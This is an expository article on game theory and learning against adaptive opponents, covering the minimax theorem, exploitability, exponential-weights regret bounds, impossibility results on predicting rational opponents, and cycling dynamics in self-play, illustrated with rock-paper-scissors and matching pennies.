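# Limits of learned AI systems against opponents that adapt

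## Games, equilibrium and opponents that adapt

A learned system gets its behaviour from data or practice rather than from moves written out by a programmer. Many such systems have opponents. A poker program plays against other players, a bidding program competes for advertising space, and a spam filter blocks messages whose senders want them delivered. Before release, developers measure how well the system does against the opponents they have. After release, a new opponent may study the system, find a weakness and change strategy to exploit it. What can anyone guarantee about the system's results then?

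Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what several parties do. Its results are firm for two players with exactly opposed interests. In other cases, they are weaker and depend on what the opponent knows and how it reacts. Rock-paper-scissors can introduce most of the ideas.

### A small game and its payoff table

A payoff table lists what each player earns for every combination of moves. Here the row player's payoff comes first in each cell and the column player's second.

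| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain equals the other's loss. This makes rock-paper-scissors a zero-sum game. If both players lost a point for every tie, they would both want to avoid ties while still competing to win. The game would then be general-sum, meaning that the players' interests may partly agree and partly conflict.

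A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as rock every time. A mixed strategy picks actions at random with stated probabilities. Suppose a player picks rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Against rock, this player is equally likely to win, tie or lose, so the average payoff is 0. The same holds against paper and scissors, and therefore against any way of choosing among them. Neither player can guarantee more than 0, because the other can use the equal mix too. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, so the value of this game is 0. When both players use the equal mix, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium.

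Most players are less even-handed. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 programs from two tournaments of the early 2000s and had them play one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. One program, R226BOT, plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. An opponent who knows these figures can work out what each reply earns per round:

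- Rock: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
- Paper: 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4
- Scissors: 0.2 − 0.2 = 0

Rock is the best response to R226BOT's strategy, meaning the strategy that earns the most against it. R226BOT loses 0.4 points a round to rock. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against a best response. The value of this game is 0, so R226BOT's exploitability is 0.4 points a round, which predicts a loss of 400 points over 1,000 rounds. In the matches, the opponent that did best against R226BOT won 399.8 points from it.

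### Von Neumann's guarantee

The equal mix has an exploitability of zero. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value, and that each player has a strategy, usually a mixed one, that secures it. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the first player uses mixed strategy x and the second uses y. The minimax theorem is then

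max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

On the left, the first player commits to x and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. With pure strategies, the player who replies has an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, whoever must announce a single move loses a point, so the left side would be −1 and the right side +1. With mixed strategies, both sides equal 0. Knowing the other player's probabilities then gives no advantage, provided the individual random draws stay unpredictable.

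An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game therefore earns at least the game's value, on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy in full. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls this "perfect defence".

The theorem also applies to games much too large for a small table. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces how von Neumann developed it. He had games as different as chess, roulette and bridge in mind, and he defined a strategy as a complete plan covering every situation that could arise. Each player then makes a single choice of plan, without knowing the others' plans. Averaging payoffs over the possible outcomes accounts for dice and shuffled cards. Two-player poker can therefore be written as a payoff table, though an enormous one.

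Even here, the guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can lose any given match. One seat may also have a negative value, but Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) point out in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that a player who alternates seats can expect at least to break even. The guarantee also requires that the payoff table include everything the opponent can do and that the strategy be an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that successful programs for no-limit Texas hold 'em solve a simplified version of the game, which gives them only an approximate equilibrium. An approximate strategy guarantees the value of the game minus the strategy's exploitability, which could be small or large.

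### More players, or interests that overlap

Von Neumann posed his question for any number of players, but in 1928 he could prove an answer only for two. A voting game from *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty with more than two. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the one in the minority loses 1. The game is zero-sum and treats all players alike, so a fair share is 0.

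Suppose a learner chooses 0 with probability p and the other two players find out p. If p is at least one half, both choose 1. The learner then loses a point whenever it chooses 0 and gets nothing otherwise, for an average of −p. If p is below one half, both choose 0, and the learner averages −(1 − p). The safest choice is p = 1/2, but the learner can still lose half a point a round on average, so every fixed strategy in this game is exploitable. Equilibrium play doesn't protect the learner, because the game has several equilibria, including everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1. If the learner follows one of these while its two opponents follow the other, it loses every round.

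General-sum payoffs cause a similar problem with only two players. Ganzfried and colleagues use the textbook example of a couple choosing between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, the wife gets 3 and the husband gets 2; if both go to the football, these payoffs are reversed. If they go to different places, both get 0. Going to either event together is an equilibrium, but a wife who chooses the opera because it is part of an equilibrium gets 0 if her husband chooses the football for the same reason. Adding a third player who takes no actions and whose payoff is the negative of the couple's total makes this a three-player zero-sum game, so the zero-sum property alone is not enough for the guarantee to hold.

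Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. Known algorithms solve two-player zero-sum games in time that grows moderately with the size of the table. For general two-player games, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reports that under standard assumptions no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every game in a reasonable time. Exploitability also needs a different definition outside two-player zero-sum games, because the traditional one covers only those games, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out.

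Equilibrium play can still do well in practice. Ganzfried and colleagues entered an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker, a small poker game with a four-card deck, against ten programs from a class project. It finished first, with about 281,000 chips against 254,000 for the runner-up. This is decent evidence that equilibrium strategies are sensible, but ten student programs are a mild test, and the result doesn't establish a limit on how much the agent could lose to two opponents who have studied it.

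### What the opponent can see and do

Four circumstances recur whenever a learned system meets an opponent, and they largely decide which guarantees are available.

Opponents differ in whether they react to past play. An oblivious opponent fixes its choices in advance. An adaptive opponent makes choices that depend on what the learner has done, or on knowledge of how the learner works. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) also defines a middle case, the memory-bounded opponent, which reacts only to the learner's last few moves. Among the rock-paper-scissors bots, for example, PIBOT takes its moves from the digits of pi whatever happens, while COPYBOT plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move. How quickly opponents change also matters. Ge and colleagues prove that in symmetric games like the voting game, a learner can approach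 its fair share if all its opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly. No learner can guarantee this if the opponents can change without limit from round to round.

An opponent may also know the learner's rule, from published code or by working it out. FREQBOT2 counts its opponent's moves and plays to beat the most frequent one. An opponent that knows this can keep the same count, predict FREQBOT2's next move and beat it. The opponent in the field that did best against FREQBOT2 took 999 of a possible 1,000 points. R226BOT ignores its opponent and never lost more than 400 points to any of them, so adapting by a predictable rule can be more dangerous than not adapting.

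Whether the learner keeps learning after deployment also matters. A trick that beats a frozen system today will keep working until its developers intervene. A system that keeps learning can correct the weakness by itself, but its opponent can then influence what it learns. Hartline reviews algorithms that a patient opponent can manipulate for extra profit.

Finally, measured exploitability depends on how many tries the opponent gets. Lanctot and colleagues measured it twice for each program. They first took the program's worst loss against any program in the field, which averaged 316 points per match. They then trained eight learning programs against each entry separately, over millions of practice matches, and the average worst loss rose to 420. Measured exploitability is therefore only a lower bound on the true value, and a low figure may mean either that a strategy is sound or that the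 search for ways to beat it was too limited.

### Transitive games, cycles and self-play

In some games, one player can be called better than another without specifying the opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every player has a rating and the result between any two players depends only on the difference in their ratings: φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), where φ is the result for player v against player w and f is the rating. If A beats B and B beats C, then A has a higher rating than C and also beats C. Elo ratings in chess use a version of this idea, in which the rating difference determines a probability of winning.

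Intransitive strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. No set of ratings can describe them, because rock would need a higher rating than scissors, scissors a higher rating than paper, and paper a higher rating than rock. Many victories are therefore weak evidence that a system will beat its next opponent, which may use a strategy from the cycle that the system has never faced.

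In self-play, a system improves by playing current or past copies of itself. In the basic version, each round of training produces a new agent that beats the latest one. The method needs no human players, always supplies an opponent of about the right strength, and has worked very well in chess and Go. But Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it assumes transitivity, meaning that an agent that beats its immediate predecessor should beat all the earlier ones too. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where training that always picks the best reply to the latest agent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

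Self-play can also settle on a strategy that works only against copies of the learner. Ge and colleagues tested it on the voting game against two fixed opponents who favoured one action by 51% to 49%. In 52 of 100 runs, self-play from scratch settled on the less popular action, which loses slightly to those opponents on average. The learner had no information during training about whom it would face. Players have also found counter-strategies that consistently beat expert-level agents in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, so a strong record against people does not rule out exploitable weaknesses.

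### What counts as doing well

Earning the game's value is the most cautious standard. RANDBOT, which chooses each move with equal probability, meets this standard. It averaged 0.2 points per match across the field and lost 1.2 to the opponent it did worst against. But it does not exploit the many weak programs in the field, whereas GREENBERG, the winner of the second tournament, averaged 288 points per match.

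Exploiting a weak opponent is a different aim from playing an equilibrium strategy. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row. It seems foolish to keep playing paper only a third of the time against them. Playing paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter each, gains ¼ of a point per round if the opponent keeps playing rock, but loses ¼ per round if the opponent was setting a trap and switches to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes a program that models its opponents, treats this as a trade-off between safety and exploitation. The extreme case was ANTIFLATBOT, written to exploit one particular program as fully as possible. It lost an average of 648 points per match, the worst result of the 43 programs in the field.

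Some strategies avoid the worst of the trade-off. GREENBERG's largest average loss to any program in the field was under 4 points, though that figure doesn't cover opponents outside the field. Jeary and Turrini work on safe exploitation, which aims to gain from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

A third standard is to match the best strategy available once the opponent's reactions are taken into account. External regret doesn't measure this, because it compares the learner's score with what the best single action would have scored against the same opponent moves. Suppose a learner facing COPYBOT has played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. COPYBOT will have answered with paper half the time and with rock and scissors a quarter each. Against those moves, scissors every round would have scored ¼ of a point a round, so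 the learner's external regret is measured against that score. But a learner who had really played scissors every round would have met rock in every round after the first and lost them all. A learner can beat COPYBOT by rotating from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock, which wins every round once COPYBOT has begun to respond.

Policy regret corrects the comparison by accounting for how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative strategy. Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent, because an opponent with unlimited memory can punish a single early move for the rest of the game.

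## The guarantee a learner can have in matching pennies

A learner can keep its external regret low against every adaptive opponent, though no learner can do the same for policy regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, low external regret is enough to earn almost the value of the game. Matching pennies, which has only two actions, shows how this works.

Two players each show heads or tails. The learner gets 1 point if the coins match, and the opponent gets 1 point if they differ. The payoffs add up to 1 in every round, so subtracting half a point from each player makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives. A learner who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does, and the value of the game is 1/2.

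### Why the learner has to randomise

Suppose the learner uses a deterministic rule, so that the history of play determines its next move. It might count the opponent's moves, as FREQBOT2 does, and play whichever side has come up more often, or heads if there is a tie. Hartline calls this "follow the leader". An opponent with a copy of the rule can use it to predict the learner's next move and show the other side. The learner starts with heads, so the opponent shows tails. The learner then switches to tails, and the opponent shows heads. The count is now tied, so the learner returns to heads and the cycle repeats. The learner loses every round, although it would have won half of them against the same moves by always playing heads.

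Every deterministic rule has the same problem, even if the rule is a large neural network. An opponent with a copy of it can hold the learner's score to 0. Over n rounds the opponent must show one of the two sides at least n/2 times, and a player who always chose that side would have scored at least n/2. The learner's average regret is therefore at least 1/2 per round. Hartline notes that follow the leader is the best possible rule when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. The problem therefore comes from facing an opponent who can react.

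### Exponential weights

External regret, the learner's shortfall against the best single action, has a simple formula. Suppose there are k actions with payoffs between 0 and h. Write u(a, i) for what action a pays in round i, and a(i) for the action the learner chose. The average external regret after n rounds is

(1/n) × [max over a of Σ u(a, i) − Σ u(a(i), i)]

where both sums run over the n rounds. A no-regret learner is one for which this average shrinks to zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

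Exponential weights, an algorithm from the 1990s, achieves this by favouring actions that have paid well without ever committing to one. It has a single setting, the step size ε, which controls how strongly it reacts to each round:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out what each action would have paid, and multiply its weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power payoff/h.
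4. Go back to step 2.

In matching pennies, a learner that sees the opponent's coin can work out the payoffs for both heads and tails. With ε = 1, it doubles the weight of the side that would have won. In the four rounds below, the opponent shows heads twice and then tails twice.

| Round | Weights (heads, tails) | Chance of playing heads | Opponent shows | Learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
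| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | Heads | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | Tails | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3 | Tails | 1/3 |

The learner's expected total is 1.7 points. Playing heads every time would have scored 2, as would playing tails every time, so the expected regret is 0.3 in total, or 0.075 a round. The learner did worst in the third round, when the opponent changed sides just after the learner had built up a strong preference for heads.

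### Why the regret stays small

The bound comes from tracking the total weight. In the example, the total goes from 2 to 3, 5, 6 and 8. Each round multiplies it by 1 plus the learner's expected payoff, so the factors are 3/2, 5/3, 6/5 and 4/3. For any other step size ε, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the factor is at most 1 + εp, where p is the expected payoff for the round. The total weight can therefore grow quickly only if the learner's expected payoffs are high.

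Let E be the learner's expected total after n rounds and B the score of the best single action. The total weight starts at k, so it ends at no more than k·e^(εE). It must also be at least as large as the weight of the best action alone, which is (1 + ε)^B. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

E ≥ (1 − ε)B − (ln k)/ε

Since B cannot exceed n, the learner falls short of the best action by at most εn + (ln k)/ε. The εn term is the cost of overreacting to single rounds, and the other is the cost of taking time to find a good action. The two are equal when ε = √(ln k / n). With payoffs up to h, this gives

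average expected regret ≤ 2h√(ln k / n)

Hartline also analyses a variant that is easier to picture, in which every action gets a random head start, usually much larger than a single round's payoff. A learner that could count the current round before deciding which action leads would score at least as much as the best single action, because it would collect the full payoff of each new leader. A real learner can't see the current round in advance, and follow the leader fails because one round can change which action leads. With the head starts, one more round rarely changes the leader, so the real learner nearly always makes the same choice as the hypothetical one. The regret bound is only slightly worse, at 2h√((1 + ln k)/n). Against an adaptive opponent, the learner should draw new head starts every round, since its moves would otherwise gradually reveal them.

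### What the bound guarantees

For matching pennies, k = 2 and h = 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the best step size is about 0.0083, and the average regret is at most 2√(0.693/10,000), or about 0.017 points a round. One side of the coin must match the opponent in at least half the rounds, so the best single action scores at least 1/2 on average. The learner can therefore expect at least 0.5 − 0.017 = 0.483 points a round, or about 4,833 points in all. This bound on average regret shrinks slowly, becoming ten times smaller with a hundred times as many rounds. The learner's actual total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of at most 50 points over 10,000 rounds.

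Choosing each move by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected score of 5,000 points without any learning. But it also earns 5,000 against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, whereas exponential weights has an expected score of at least 6,833. Exponential weights also doesn't need to know the payoff table, and therefore which mix is safe, in advance. The same reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, some single action earns at least the game's value against whatever mixture of moves the opponent has played, so a learner with low external regret earns nearly that value.

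The argument holds even if the opponent knows the payoff table, the algorithm, its step size, every past move and the exact probabilities the learner is about to use. Only the current random draw has to stay secret. An opponent who sees the draw before moving wins every round, just as against a deterministic rule. A program whose random number generator has a guessable seed is equally vulnerable, however good its algorithm.

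### What an informed opponent can still collect

The guarantee allows the opponent to win up to 167 points more than the game's value over 10,000 rounds. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines how much of such a surplus an opponent can take by knowing the learner's rule. It studies a family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader, which choose the mix with the best past score minus a penalty for lopsided mixes. One choice of penalty gives exponential weights. The opponent knows the payoff table and the rule, and may use the learner's current probabilities. The opponent's surplus can't exceed the learner's regret, but the paper proves that it can be of the same order.

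In some games the opponent can win more than the game's value without reacting to the learner. In one of their examples, the learner has four actions and the game's value is 0. When the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, two of the learner's actions break even and the other two lose 2/3 of a point a round. The learner starts by playing all four equally often and loses points to the opponent while it learns which ones are bad. For exponential weights with a small step size ε, these losses add up to about 0.69/ε points, which is 69 points at ε = 0.01. In general, the opponent's surplus is proportional to the number of bad actions divided by the step size, so a learner that adjusts slowly loses more.

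An opponent that plays a fixed fair coin collects no surplus in matching pennies, because both of the learner's actions do equally well against it. To collect a surplus, the opponent has to alternate between heads and tails. Suppose it starts with heads. In odd rounds the learner's weights are equal and it wins half the time. In even rounds the learner favours heads just as the opponent shows tails, so the learner's chance of winning falls to 1/(2 + ε), where ε is the step size. With ε = 1, the learner wins a third of the even rounds, and its average over all rounds is 5/12 instead of 1/2. With the step size of 0.0083, the average loss is only about 0.001 a round, or 10 points over 10,000 rounds. Increasing ε to 0.1 raises the total to about 119 points. The surplus is proportional to the step size times the number of rounds, so a learner that adjusts quickly loses more.

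The learner can't make both parts of the surplus small at once. The best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√n, which leaves a total surplus of order √n. Someone who knew that the game was matching pennies could set the step size to zero and toss a fair coin every round, but a learner who doesn't know the game can't safely do that. Changing the penalty doesn't remove the surplus either. With one alternative penalty, the learner drops a bad action completely after a finite time, while with exponential weights it keeps playing the action with smaller and smaller probability, but the surplus is of the same order for both.

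The surplus per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, so the guarantee survives. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also prove that alternation works in most games with random payoffs, with a probability of about 99% when each side has ten actions. But the surplus they can guarantee in games of that size is tiny. For exponential weights, it is less than a trillionth of the step size per round. Their results establish how the surplus grows with the number of rounds much better than its size in large games. They also assume a constant step size and leave learners who adjust it during play to future work.

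### Predicting the opponent is harder than earning the value

Exponential weights earns close to the value of the game without forecasting anything. Predicting the opponent is more ambitious. It means knowing the probability of each move the opponent could make next, though not the outcome of a random draw. A player who could do this against any opponent would know when it was safe to exploit a weakness.

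No forecasting rule can predict every opponent well. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) studies when players who choose the best reply to their beliefs can also predict each other. A footnote in the working version describes an opponent who does the opposite of any given forecast. This opponent always shows heads if the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and always shows tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. Randomising protects a player's earnings because the draw is secret, but it doesn't protect a forecast, which is itself a probability that an opponent who knows the rule can work out.

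A forecaster therefore has to rule out some opponents in advance. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analyzed learning under such a restriction in their 1993 paper *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Each player starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might use for the whole repeated game. Each plays a best response to that belief and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. A belief contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using. If both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

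An example shows why a grain is enough. Suppose the opponent's true strategy is deterministic and the belief gives it a probability of 1/1,000. The belief then always assigns the opponent's whole sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1,000. Each round in which the forecast gives the actual move only a 50% chance halves that probability, so there can be at most nine such rounds.

It is difficult to find beliefs that contain a grain of truth when both players reason this way, because each player's best response has to be among the strategies that the other considered possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of Kalai and Lehrer's that meets this condition. The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do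 better if both cooperate. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until anyone defects, and then to defect for ever. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, but this set of strategies is very narrow.

### Nachbar's conflict between predicting and optimising

Nachbar asks whether a broader set could work. He supposes that each player regards certain strategies as conventional. He wants the players to learn to predict each other whenever both play conventional strategies, and he wants each player to have a conventional strategy that is a best response to its belief. He also requires the sets to be "neutral", so that they don't build in the equilibrium that learning is supposed to explain. They must not depend on the payoffs or favour any player or action, and adding actions must not shrink them. If a set contains a strategy,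 it must also contain trivial variations on it, such as swapping heads and tails. If it contains a randomised strategy, it must also contain a deterministic one that always picks a move the randomised strategy might have made.

In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs satisfy both requirements for both players. If the player who wants to match uses any deterministic conventional strategy, neutrality implies that the opponent's set contains a strategy that mismatches it every time. A player who could learn to predict this opponent would not keep losing to it, so the matching player's strategy can't be a best response to that player's belief. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses too. The theorem covers matching pennies however patient the players are. For the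 general class of games without a weakly dominant strategy (one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does), it requires players who care little enough about the future. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) proves a more general version.

His simplest example has three conventional strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin every round. A player who gives each of them some probability can learn to predict any of the three. But the natural best response is to watch the opponent's first move and then play the winning reply to it in every later round, which is not one of the three strategies. If both players do this, one wins every round from the second onwards. The loser has seen the opponent switch between heads and tails once, which rules out both constant strategies, so the loser concludes that the opponent is tossing a fair coin. Every reply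 is equally good against a fair coin, so the loser has no reason to change.

An exponential-weights learner in the losing player's position would soon switch to the side of the penny that kept winning, and it has no theory of the opponent that could prevent the switch. Nachbar says the theorem shows only that prediction may fail, not that it must or even that it is likely to.

### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

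Nachbar's result depends on what counts as a reasonable set of strategies. Dean Foster and Peyton Young removed that dependence in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Their theorem does not restrict the players' prior beliefs or learning rules, but it adds uncertainty about payoffs.

In their version of matching pennies, the players win prizes instead of money. B buys A an ice cream if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows its own tastes but not the other's. Suppose A expects B to show tails and therefore chooses tails for certain. If B predicts this, B shows heads, and A's forecast is wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising.

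A rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same. In Foster and Young's example, B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if 0.127 times its value for one outcome plus 0.873 times its value for another equals the corresponding sum for its other action. B's values come from a continuous range, and by any given round there are only finitely many possible histories and so finitely many possible forecasts. The probability that B's values satisfy one of these equations exactly is therefore zero.

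This version of the argument assumes that players think only about the current round. Patient players might follow elaborate plans under which they are sometimes predictable without randomising. Foster and Young prove that good prediction would still force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

The full theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount, which only the player who receives it observes, and then stays fixed. The players are perfectly rational, discount the future and learn only from observed actions. Under these conditions, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. Forecasts can be right some of the time, but they are substantially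 wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the "unpredictability of rational agents" among the proven limits on AI, but that label is broader than the theorem. Real programs optimise only approximately, and the argument about exact indifference doesn't cover a player who randomises when two actions are nearly equal in value. The theorem also doesn't contradict the guarantee for exponential weights, because that algorithm doesn't play best responses or make forecasts.

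### Replies to the impossibility results

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires players to be ready for opponents they should never meet. Nachbar's proof relies on an opponent he calls an "evil twin", whose play makes the player's strategy a bad one. In a coordination game, where both players want to make compatible choices, such an opponent also hurts itself, so rational players can give it zero probability. Norman requires only that players be able to learn the play that optimising opponents would produce, which makes learning possible in many coordination games. This weaker requirement doesn't help in matching pennies, where the evil twin gains from every mismatch.

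Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that does contain a grain of truth in matching pennies. The set includes every computable strategy and the best responses to suitable beliefs over the set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can query about the probable output of other programs, including programs that use the same oracle. A program could query whether it is more likely to output heads or tails and then output the opposite. The reflective oracle answers that query at random, so the program outputs each with probability 1/2. This avoids the contradiction that any fixed answer would create.

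Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the construction because the set contains randomised strategies with no deterministic counterpart in the set, which violates his condition on deterministic strategies. Foster and Young's does not apply because the set is countable and the payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle's answers can also make two actions exactly equal in value, which a rational player needs in order to randomise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave the same explanation for an earlier version of the construction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions and those of others. In repeated matching pennies, Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with these beliefs eventually come close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the players care mostly about the current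 round, each ends up playing approximately 50:50.

This answers whether such beliefs can exist in theory, but it doesn't provide a practical way to predict an opponent. The players must share the same oracle, and the oracle is only limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell from them how close the latest one is.

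## Why learning circles in rock-paper-scissors

A no-regret learner earns close to the value of a zero-sum game without predicting its opponent. When two such learners play rock-paper-scissors against each other, their strategies circle around the equilibrium rather than settling on it, and with ordinary exponential weights the circles get wider.

### Nineteen rounds between two learners

Suppose two learners each start with a weight of 2 on rock and 1 each on paper and scissors, so both play rock half the time at first. Both use exponential weights with ε = 1, so after each round they multiply each action's weight by 2^payoff, where payoff is the action's average payoff against the other learner's current mix. The game is symmetric and both learners start with the same mix, so their mixes stay identical.

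Against the starting mix, rock earns 0, paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and scissors earns 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. The weights become 2, 1.19 and 0.84, which raises paper's share from 25% to 30%. The table shows how the mix changes from there, with its exploitability per round in the last column.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | Gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper | 0.25 |
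| 4 | 41% | 43% | 17% | Paper | 0.24 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | 22% | Scissors | 0.38 |
| 10 | 11% | 41% | 47% | Scissors | 0.30 |
| 13 | 17% | 15% | 67% | Rock | 0.52 |
| 16 | 47% | 7% | 46% | Rock | 0.40 |
| 19 | 76% | 10% | 14% | Paper | 0.62 |

While rock is common, paper wins more often than it loses, so both learners shift towards paper. That gives scissors the advantage, and later rock again. Each learner responds to a mix of moves that the other is already changing, so neither settles on playing all three equally often. The peaks also get higher, from 58% for paper to 67% for scissors and 76% for rock.

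The circles widen because the total weight grows. The payoffs of the three actions always add up to zero, so the product of the three weights stays at 2, and the product of the three probabilities is 2 divided by the cube of the total weight. This second product is largest when the probabilities are equal, and a smaller product means a more lopsided mix. Each round multiplies the total weight by the average of 2^payoff over the learner's own mix. The payoffs themselves average zero under that mix, because two identical mixes tie on average. Since 2^x curves upwards, the average of 2^payoff is at least 1, and it equals 1 only at the equal mix. From any other start the total keeps growing, here from 4 to 5.72 in 19 rounds.

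Researchers usually measure distance from equilibrium with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of x\*(ln x\* − ln x), where x\* is an action's equilibrium probability and x is its current probability. The divergence rises from 0.06 to 0.41 for each of these learners.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this drift occurs more generally in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that uses every action. Learners using multiplicative weights, another name for exponential weights, move away from the equilibrium and towards mixes that almost ignore some actions. The result also covers other follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms, learners with different step sizes, and step sizes that decrease over time. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same tendency when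 chance enters the updates, so the drift does not depend on the learners seeing each other's exact mix.

### The closed loops of continuous learning

With smaller steps, the total weight grows less on each lap. In the limit, where the learners adjust continuously, it doesn't grow at all and the loop closes. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a more general result in this limit for the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family. In every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, play is recurrent, which means that from almost every starting point, the two mixes come back arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

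Their proof tracks how far each action's accumulated score is ahead of another's, since these differences determine the mix. Two facts about the differences are enough:

- The motion preserves volume, like the flow of an incompressible fluid. An action's score changes at a rate that depends on the opponent's mix and not on the learner's own, so a cloud of starting points can't shrink to a single point.
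- A measure of the players' combined distance from equilibrium stays constant, which stops the differences from growing without limit.

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a motion with both properties almost always returns near its starting point. Changing the penalty changes the shape of the loops but doesn't remove them, even if the two players use different penalties. Recurrence also occurs in networks of players where each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

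If no equilibrium uses every action, the learners gradually stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep moving among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Rock-paper-scissors, matching pennies and poker require randomising, so this exception is little help in games where exploitation is the main worry.

### Average play and current play

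The learners' average behaviour is much harder to exploit than their current behaviour. Over the 19 rounds, the average mix is 35% rock, 30% paper and 36% scissors. The best response to that average wins 0.06 a round, compared with 0.62 for the best response to the mix in round 19.

This follows from the regret guarantee. Suppose the first learner has earned u per round on average, so the second has earned −u. The first learner's regret is what its best single action earns against the second's average mix, minus u. The second learner's regret is what its best single action earns against the first's average mix, plus u. Adding the two cancels u:

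regret of first + regret of second = exploitability of first's average mix + exploitability of second's average mix

If both players' regrets shrink to zero, their average mixes approach equilibrium strategies. The equation does not involve the current mix, which can be anywhere on the loop.

The difference matters when developers train a system by self-play and then release the last version. In this example, releasing the mix from round 19 would let an opponent who always plays paper win 0.62 a round for as long as the system stays unchanged. Stopping at round 4 would have limited the loss to 0.24 a round, but only by luck. The developers could instead save all 19 versions and draw one at random before each game, which reproduces the average mix exactly. With large neural networks, that means storing many copies or training another network to imitate their average behaviour. Averaging the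 networks' parameters takes fewer resources, but it doesn't generally average their behaviour.

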